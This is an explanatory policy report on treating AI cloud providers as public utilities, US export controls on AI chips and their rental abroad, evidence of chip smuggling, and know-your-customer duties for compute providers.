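# Should AI Cloud Providers Be Regulated as Utilities? Controls on Who May Buy, Rent and Build Large Computing Clusters

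## What cloud providers sell, and what makes a business a public utility

Cloud providers run large data centres and rent out processing power and storage over the internet, charging customers for what they use. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model and then running it for users can take tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and many developers rent those chips from a few cloud companies. Governments already restrict who may buy or rent such computing power, largely to keep it from rival states. Some lawyers and campaigners argue that a regulator should also oversee cloud providers' terms and prices, as it would a public utility's, because computing has become as necessary as rail transport or electricity.

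*Compute* means computing power used to train or run AI. An *AI chip*, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the calculations AI models need. A *cluster* is a large number of AI chips networked so they can work on one task.

### From the chip designer to the AI developer

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a set of legislative proposals from Vanderbilt University, divides the AI industry into four layers. Applications run on AI models, the models run in cloud data centres, and the data centres run on AI chips.

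The designer of an AI chip, most often the American company Nvidia, pays a contract manufacturer to produce it. Google and Amazon also design chips, which they install in their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that finished chips may go to a firm that assembles servers before they reach the company that will own them. The owner needs a building with a very large electricity supply and enough cooling to carry off the heat. Once the servers run as a cluster, the owner can use it or rent it out. An AI developer then trains models on the cluster and sells access to them, often through the same cloud.

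Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts this hardware in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million of them already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at that date and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies owned very little of what they used. The estimates are loose (OpenAI's figure could be anywhere between 1.25 and 2.2 million), but even at the top of the range the best-known AI laboratories account for a minority of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users, add AI features to those companies' products, or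 serve other cloud customers.

Cloud providers sell services that differ in how much software they include. *Infrastructure as a service* supplies processors, storage and network connections that customers program themselves. *Platform as a service* adds ready-made software, such as databases and tools for training models, that customers use to build their own programs. Because the line between the two is blurry, Ramzanali treats them as one market and aims every proposal at both. Finished applications, such as web-based email, form a separate, less concentrated market that the proposals do not cover.

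### Who owns the machines

The largest general cloud providers go by the name of *hyperscalers*, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year before. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these shares from the market analysts Synergy Research Group:

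| Provider | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | 4% |

The top three together took 61 per cent, down from the 63 per cent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) had reported a year earlier (the rounded figures above add up to 62). The decline followed two years of slow gains, in a market that doubled in eight quarters.

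Those numbers cover all cloud work, including plenty unrelated to AI. Epoch AI measures ownership of AI compute instead, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and roughly three quarters of that is its own TPUs. Hyperscalers keep many of their chips for themselves, so the two measures can move in opposite directions, and a company's share of the world's AI chips is a poor guide to how many an outside customer could rent.

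*Neoclouds*, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, puts their capital cost per megawatt at about half that of a conventional cloud facility. The saving comes partly from packing far more computing into each rack and partly from leaving out back-up power. A training run interrupted by a power failure can usually restart from its last saved state, so many neoclouds omit the duplicate supply lines and diesel generators that a bank's data centre would need. CoreWeave has reported more than one gigawatt of active power capacity, and Crusoe has announced 4.9 gigawatts under contract.

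Neoclouds remain small by revenue, with CoreWeave holding about 2 per cent of the cloud market. But their orders are very large. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by the analyst firm GlobalData that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during 2026. Neoclouds borrow most of the money they need to fill such orders, and some of their support comes from their own suppliers. Nvidia, for example, has invested in both CoreWeave and Nebius. GlobalData's analyst warns that if lenders pull back, neoclouds may never deliver the capacity they have sold.

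Some of these companies rent their data centres from a *landlord*, a developer that supplies the building, power and cooling while the tenant supplies the chips. A developer that does only this appears in neither of the counts above, because it owns no chips and sells no cloud service. Some developers and outside investors instead own a data centre jointly with the technology company that uses it. Epoch AI says this is true of some of xAI's sites and will be true of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building.

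The last group is *developers who own their clusters*. Elon Musk's xAI was for some time the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX has since bought xAI and begun renting out some of the capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. The combined company now has 3 per cent of the cloud market. Meta owns a very large stock of chips but, as of early 2026, had no cloud business. It rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave.

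These categories overlap. Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. Anthropic owns almost none of its hardware, but Synergy's ranking of cloud providers includes it with a 2 per cent share, presumably because businesses pay to run its models as a service. Anyone drafting a rule for "cloud providers" has to decide which of these companies it covers. Ramzanali's proposals exempt private clouds, which are computers that a company runs for its own use, so they would not cover Meta's data centres, however large those became.

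### The utility bargain

A public utility is a business whose service people find so essential that a regulator oversees its prices, its quality and its duty to serve. According to NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, a primer from the association of American state regulators, a utility must provide safe and adequate service to everyone who applies, on equal terms and at a just and reasonable price. In return, it may charge a price that gives an efficient company a reasonable opportunity to attract capital, it is protected from competitors, and it may take private land for its lines if it compensates the owner.

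The primer also uses the economist James Bonbright's definition of a utility as a business that supplies continuous or repeated service through a permanent physical connection between its plant and the customer's premises. A cloud provider fits this definition less well than a water company does, because its customers reach it over network lines that other companies often own, and those customers can in principle use the same lines to reach a competitor.

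Regulators often describe the exchange of protection for duties as a "regulatory compact". Peskoe (2016), in *Utility Regulation Should not Be Characterized as a "Regulatory Compact"*, objects that no such contract exists. The phrase first appeared in a regulator's order in 1982, seventy-five years after states began to regulate electricity prices, and utilities then used it to argue against competition and for higher rates. In the 1982 case, Boston Edison wanted its customers to pay for a nuclear plant it had cancelled. The Massachusetts regulator let it recover only part of the cost, ruling that the company should have abandoned the project in June 1980 and that its spending after that was imprudent.

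Peskoe seems right that the law gives a utility a fair chance at a return and that a legislature can change the terms. The chance is still a good one, because a utility has captive customers and no competition, and its main risk is that the regulator will turn down its requests. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) refers to a "guaranteed rate of profit", which overstates the legal position but is a fair description of such a business.

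### How it arose

The duties are much older than the regulators. Medieval English law imposed them on anyone who followed a "public calling", including innkeepers, ferrymen, blacksmiths and surgeons. According to *Historical Distortion* (Cherry, 2015), these people had to serve all comers on reasonable request, at a reasonable price and with adequate care, but most trades had shed the obligation by the end of the eighteenth century, while innkeepers and carriers kept it. Around 1670 the judge Matthew Hale wrote that private property "affected with a public interest" ceases to be a purely private matter, a phrase that later lawyers relied on. *Core Case Law in U.S. Public Utility Regulation* (Beecher, 2017) places Hale's treatises at the head of the American case law. Two centuries after Hale wrote, the US Supreme Court relied on him in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) to uphold a state's limits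 on what the owners of grain elevators could charge, as the article *Affected With a Public Interest* recounts.

Before they were regulated, railways gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 per cent while farmers and small firms paid full price. They also charged more per mile for short rural journeys than for long ones. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which set up a standing commission. According to Cherry, Congress acted because neither competition nor lawsuits had protected customers against large corporations. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) compares the railways' practices with the private discounts that cloud companies give favoured AI developers.

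The electricity industry itself asked for regulation. In the early years, cities commonly gave a franchise, the right to string wires across the streets, to every company that applied. The companies competed for the same wealthy downtown customers, built duplicate lines, and then failed or merged. In 1913 Samuel Insull, the most powerful utility executive of the period, said the one great advantage of a state commission was "protection". Investors would lend cheaply to a company that was shielded from rivals. Many cities were also considering running the electricity supply themselves, and Insull argued that private companies had to accept "the obligations of monopoly" to prevent this. Wisconsin and New York passed the first state laws on electricity rates in 1907, and by 1922 thirty-seven states had similar ones. Federal regulation followed in 1935, after holding companies that had escaped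 state regulation collapsed in the Depression.

Starting in the 1990s, about half the states opened electricity sales to competition but kept the local wires as a regulated monopoly. Utility regulation can therefore apply to one layer of an industry and leave the next to the market, which is roughly what its supporters want for the cloud.

### Common carriers and competition law

A *common carrier* is a business that must serve all lawful customers on equal terms. Railways are the classic case. In American telecommunications, the rules are in Title II of the Communications Act, which lets the federal regulator supervise carriers' charges and practices (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Common carriage overlaps with utility status, but Cherry distinguishes them by origin. A carrier takes on its duties by offering its service to the public, whereas a public utility gets its status from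 a government franchise. A business can be both, as American telephone companies were even in the early twentieth century, when they had competitors.

Cherry also concludes that neither status depends on monopoly. Many economists assume that it does, as do Nie and colleagues, who describe utilities as "essentially legal monopolies". If Cherry has the history right, having three large cloud providers and many small ones does not by itself rule out a duty to serve, though it may weaken the practical case for one. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, denies that common carriage is a coherent field of law or helps much in judging internet regulation. It seems safer to argue about which duties cloud providers should have than about what to call them.

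Ordinary competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids cartels, the abuse of monopoly power and mergers that would harm competition. It otherwise leaves a company free to choose its customers and set its prices. Courts and agencies mostly step in after someone has broken a rule, whereas a utility regulator sets continuing requirements in advance.

Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission inquiry which found that a hyperscaler had given a large AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips. Under competition law, the start-up would have to prove that the provider had market power and that its conduct harmed competition. Under common carriage, it would only have to show that it had asked for ordinary service and that the provider had unreasonably discriminated against it. A full utility regulator could also set the price and press the provider to build enough capacity for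 both customers.

### Three meanings of "treat data centres as utilities"

People who use this phrase may have any of three policies in mind.

*Economic regulation of the cloud* applies the utility model most literally. Nie and colleagues want state utility commissions to require transparent prices, equal treatment and services that work with competitors' services. Ramzanali wants Congress to require neutrality and bar cloud companies from owning businesses that compete with their customers. Both plans impose the duties of the old utility bargain but omit most of its protections, including the exclusive territory and shelter from competition that Insull wanted.

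*Using providers as security checkpoints* is a different idea involving the same companies. Because so many developers rent computing power, a government can watch or limit AI development by telling providers whom to check, report or turn away. In this role, a provider resembles a utility only in that developers depend on it. Measures of this kind include know-your-customer checks, which oblige a provider to verify who a customer is before serving it, export controls that extend to rented chips, and licences for large clusters.

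*Rules on the electricity that data centres draw* treat the data centre as a utility's customer rather than as a utility itself. In Ohio the power company AEP stopped accepting new data-centre requests in 2023, and in 2025 it won approval for special terms. According to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, a large data centre there must sign a twelve-year contract and pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity reserved for it, whether or not it uses that much. Regulators can set such terms under existing electricity law, and state control over grid connection may prove a powerful way to influence who builds what. But these rules don't determine whom the data centre must serve. Nie and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite the cloud companies' hold over electricity suppliers as a reason to make the cloud itself a utility. Rising household bills are a reason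 to change what data centres pay for power, and Ohio did that without regulating computing.

Economic regulation and security checkpoints are harder to keep apart, because utility law requires a company to serve customers it would rather refuse, while access controls require it to turn away some it would gladly serve. Ramzanali's proposals include both a neutrality rule and a duty to check customers in a single bill. The two need not conflict, since even medieval innkeepers had to honour only reasonable requests. But someone has to decide which requests for a cluster of a hundred thousand chips are reasonable, what evidence to use, and how a rejected customer can appeal. The main question in deciding whether to regulate cloud companies as utilities is whether one body of rules can settle these matters and still prevent providers from settling them in their own favour.

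## Export controls on chips and on renting them from abroad

Current US controls on access to computing power work by regulating chips. The US government has little direct authority over a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, but it claims authority over the Nvidia processors in that company's servers and can attach conditions to their sale and use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets those conditions. For four years, the conditions governed who could own an AI chip and which country it could go to. Since 19 November 2026, they have also governed who may rent large numbers of these chips.

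### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS can require a licence for an *export*, which sends an item out of the United States, and for a *reexport*, which sends it from one foreign country to another. It can also require one for an *in-country transfer*, which changes who uses the item, or for what, within a single foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction even over a chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre and never enters the United States, if its makers used American technology. Chip designers and factories depend so heavily on American software and machinery that the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip on the world market.

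The controls on AI chips began with a rule of 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS ended this workaround by dropping the test of connection speed and looking mainly at computing power.

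Its measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so TPP is about the same for both. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin.

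Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is based as well as where the chips are sent. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese company even if it takes delivery in Singapore.

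### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes its subject as the "global diffusion of large clusters" and of the most advanced models. BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* explains that the top tier would have needed no licences, the middle tier would have had a presumption of approval, and the bottom tier, which included China, would have had a presumption of denial.

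The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen close allies. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Singapore, were in the middle tier, where approval was presumed up to a cap. Each of these countries could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 H100s), did not count towards the cap.

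Cloud companies could get around a country's ceiling if BIS approved them as trusted operators, but the approval limited where they could build. A company from a top-tier country had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An approved company from a middle-tier country got its own ceiling, which would have risen to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. Had the scheme survived, BIS would have had direct influence over where Microsoft and Amazon put their data centres.

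Companies did not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, and for eighteen months exporters worked without one. Some of them asked whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers had lapsed too, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. BIS replied in May 2026 that the requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep running chips already in use "until further notice".

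Meanwhile the administration had relaxed the control on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved certain chips for China, of which Nvidia's H200 is the best known, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments to China at half the volume the seller ships to American users and require an independent laboratory to test every shipment. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

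By early 2026, a Chinese developer could apply for permission to buy H200s, or rent newer and faster chips in Malaysia without permission.

### Why renting was not exporting

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that freedom to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reasoned that the customer sends in data and gets back results, and no controlled item changes hands. It reaffirmed this view in 2014. The policy did little harm when people mostly rented computers to host websites, but for a company training an AI model, owning the chips or renting them makes little difference, provided it can use them for long enough.

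Under the November 2026 rule, BIS regulates the physical chip according to what its owner will do with it, a technique known as an *end-use control*. The rule does not declare that renting is an export, although some news summaries, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it that way. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the old position still formally stands but covers much less. This technique explains several oddities in the rule, including its largest gap.

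### The rule of November 2026, step by step

The new control is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains its purpose and scope, using the term "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in line with an executive order. Suppose a neocloud in Japan orders 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a server maker in Taiwan and plans to rent 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company.

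The server maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to such a customer. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of the facts. A server maker therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership as part of customer checks.

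*Headquarters and ultimate parent.* The Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The nationality of a company's founders or staff does not matter. A Chinese engineer's start-up with a genuine head office in Tokyo falls outside the rule, which gives Chinese founders a reason to move. The rule also covers indirect access, so the neocloud could not avoid needing a licence by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knew was serving the Chinese company.

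A licence is needed when the volume exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. The 500 chips come to 18,000,000, so this order needs one. An order for 300 could have gone ahead without a licence if the neocloud had no other Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a data centre, which suggests that operators must add up the computing power rented to all their Chinese customers there. Ten start-ups renting 100 H100s each would then put a site over the limit.

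*Linked data centres.* If the neocloud split the 500 chips between two buildings, BIS would still count them together if the buildings were networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. As far as the firm's description shows, the rule does not add together unconnected sites that belong to different companies. A Chinese developer could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated neoclouds. It would struggle to train one large model across them, since training needs fast connections between chips, but it could easily run finished models on them.

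*Later changes of use.* If the Chinese customer appears a year after the chips have arrived, the neocloud must apply for a licence even though nobody ships anything, because a change in end use inside one country counts as an in-country transfer. The duty applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. It also applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. Export law normally ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but BIS has removed that allowance here.

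The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on what the software does, but the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops language models, does a lot of both. An operator that relies on the exception will need some way to tell the two uses apart.

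*Existing services.* Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". The penalty is indirect, probably because an operator who continues the service has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used, so BIS threatens to withhold the next shipment. BIS also takes a position on the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, but Morrison Foerster calls that position "contestable".

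BIS will review applications case by case. For the H200, this matches its policy on direct sales. For the newest chips, which BIS would normally refuse to license for China, renting may remain easier than buying.

Under a separate part of the rule, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. If the neocloud in the example were in Thailand, its supplier would need a licence whoever the customers were. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are excluded if the exporter files reports. Amazon can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips without a licence, while a Malaysian rival has to apply for one. The exclusion covers only the destination, so Amazon would still need a licence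 to supply chips for a large Chinese customer there.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Dividing the limit by each chip's rating gives the number a data centre can offer to covered customers. The ratings here follow from Nvidia's published speeds:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000, depending on the server | about 200–220 |

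The B300 scores so highly because it is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, and BIS rates each chip at the bit length that gives the highest score. On 8-bit numbers it is no faster than a B200. A customer whose software needs the longer numbers will reach the limit with less useful computing power than the rating implies.

To see what a cluster at the limit could do, take 760 H100s. Each can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice a training run achieves perhaps 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, and 90 days contain 7.78 million seconds:

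760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per word fragment processed. A cluster just under the limit could repeat that run in a little over four months. It would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which the largest models had already exceeded in 2025.

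The threshold therefore does what BIS wants at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than two thousand times the limit. But the limit is tight for smaller users. The Diffusion Rule treated 26.9 million TPP a year as too little to count against a country's ceiling, although that allowance was never meant for Chinese companies. A Chinese hospital group or car maker that runs someone else's model for its own staff could exceed 12 million TPP, and the company renting it the chips would then need a licence on the same terms as for an AI laboratory. BIS intends to limit running advanced models as well as training them, which is an argument for a low number. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027 and may focus more on why BIS chose 12 million in particular.

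### Megaspeed and the evidence of smuggling

Chinese companies can get the use of chips built for other countries in two ways. Smugglers can bring the chips into China, which was already illegal, or data centres elsewhere can rent them out, which was legal. The best-known case, that of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, may involve both. Megaspeed bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of passing chips on. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a suspicion that it sold remote access to Chinese companies.

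Reports differ on the sums involved. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published by The Information, links her to more than $7 billion of sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting a relationship with her, and BIS issued its rule within days. Nvidia has since reinstated him. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smuggling is taking place, and that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

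If Megaspeed only rented out chips that stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, it may not have broken export law at the time. That possibility is a good argument for the new rule and a reason not to count every chip in the case as smuggled.

The most detailed public evidence on the wider trade comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips, comparable to the number held by a leading American AI laboratory.

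Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, since Taiwan records where it ships goods while China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for trade with China. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the paper looks at prices as well. Goods recorded under Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a steep rise in 2026, and only servers full of AI chips cost that much.

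The price evidence is persuasive, and large-scale smuggling seems well established, but the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to support. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw perhaps 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, from shipments that these statistics miss, or from the firm's private sources, which outsiders cannot check. Customs data also cannot separate licensed from unlicensed chips, although the licensed H200s had to leave from the United States after testing and so should not appear as Malaysian trade.

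### Finding the chip and controlling access to it

Congress has been considering two further measures to close different gaps in the controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of controlled chips to build in a way to verify the chips' location and to report signs of diversion to BIS.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A smuggler can add to the delay but cannot cut it below the signal's travel time, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. It cannot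 be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it to respond from a computer in the right place. It is also imprecise where network routes are long or congested. If a chip doesn't respond, that is grounds for suspicion, but an inspector still has to go and look. Customers may also dislike location checks. Nvidia has developed optional location software but opposes compulsory tracking and any means of disabling a chip remotely, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Location verification also does nothing about rental, because a customer abroad can use a rented chip remotely while it stays at the location its owner declared.

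The Remote Access Security Act addresses rental directly. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, so that BIS could control a foreign customer's remote use of a chip in the same way as the chip's export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation.

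The bill would still be useful even though BIS has acted without it, because section 744.24 applies only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer inside a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new rule thus leaves a Chinese developer better placed to rent ten thousand chips in Virginia than in Johor. American authorities can inspect a building in Virginia, but that helps little if the aim is to deny the developer computing power. The bill would let BIS close this gap and would give the 90-day demand to existing operators a firmer legal basis.

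### Costs, enforcement and diplomacy

The market reacted within days. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's earlier policy had allowed up to half the capacity to go to them, and the rule permits hundreds of chips per site. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries on the list, and banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis tallied $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

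Supporters can answer that much of this is a transfer rather than a loss. Thousands of B300s intended for Chinese tenants have come up for sale, Asian data centres are looking for American customers, and Stan reports that rental prices for the chip fell about 7 per cent in a month, so other developers get cheaper computing. That does not help a neocloud that borrowed heavily to build for a Chinese tenant, or a small Chinese customer that the rule was never meant to reach. A wilful breach of export law carries up to twenty years in prison. A seller facing that risk will refuse far more customers than the law requires, and nobody has to give those customers a reason or hear an appeal.

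The exclusion for American companies spares BIS from examining every shipment to a hyperscaler, and those companies have the most to lose by cheating. But it also gives them an advantage over local competitors in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. In the longer term, this weakens the government's case for leaving the big American clouds' prices and terms to competition, because the government itself has made it harder for others to compete with them.

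The first doubt about enforcement is whether BIS can see who is renting the chips. A change of tenant may leave only a contract and new passwords, without the customs records that a shipment creates. In 2023 BIS had a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests little confidence in the agency that must apply it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

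The best reply is that BIS can enforce the rule through a handful of suppliers. Every neocloud needs next year's chips, nearly all of which come from Nvidia through a few server makers, so the threat of losing supply removes much of the need for inspections. The early refusals suggest that this threat works against companies that want to stay in business, but it will do less to deter a shell company that buys once and disappears. The rule may also relocate Chinese computing more than reduce it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas.

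BIS also acted alone, using its powers under the 2018 Act to put the rule into force before taking comments. The same Act shields export decisions from most ordinary court review. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia and Singapore host American companies and are important links in their supply chains, and their governments may resent learning about such measures on the day of publication. The Diffusion Rule caused similar resentment. The new rule is a substantial improvement because it names five countries instead of imposing caps on most of the world, though those five may not see it that way.

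China has threatened countermeasures and has effective ones available. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its restricted lists, and China announced new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes how each side then suspended its measure for a year. Supporters of strict export controls can cite the exchange as proof that the controls are useful in negotiations. But a data centre takes years to build and longer to pay off, and an operator deciding whom to build for has to consider that governments may suspend a rule at their next summit.

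## Customer checks and reporting by cloud providers

Under the November 2026 export rule, a data-centre operator must find out who owns its customers before it rents them large numbers of chips. Some researchers propose giving cloud providers a broader, permanent role in regulating AI. Governments already require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious payments. A cloud provider could likewise identify its largest customers, measure how much computing they use and tell a regulator if a customer seems to be breaking a rule.

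*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that the government can't take back an exported chip or see what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud provider can meter rented chips and switch them off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies, which they thought would cost American providers business and push China towards its own suppliers. They wanted to identify large users and restrict only the worrying ones.

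### Four jobs for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe four roles that a provider could take on.

*Securing systems* means protecting buildings, networks and machines so that nobody steals a customer's model or training data. Heim and colleagues thought that good providers, with their customers' help, could already stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.

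*Keeping records* would require little new work, because providers already store details of who rented which machines, and for how long, to bill their customers. Investigators could ask for the records after an accident or a crime. Governments could also use anonymous totals to track how much compute developers are using.

*Verifying* takes more effort. The provider confirms that a customer is who it says it is and is doing roughly what it said it would. For most customers, an occasional spot check might be enough, as with tax audits.

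*Enforcing rules* means slowing or cutting off a customer's access, for example until a developer proves it has reported a large training run to the government. Providers can already close an account, but they can't yet block a particular model because recognising it would require reading the customer's code or data.

A government can adopt some of these roles without the others. Requiring a provider to keep records and hand them over only when an investigator asks is much less intrusive than requiring it to police customers, and the provider doesn't have to judge anybody. The more judgement a provider exercises, the more supervision it needs, particularly if it owns a stake in one of the developers it is supposed to check. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing providers and protecting whistleblowers.

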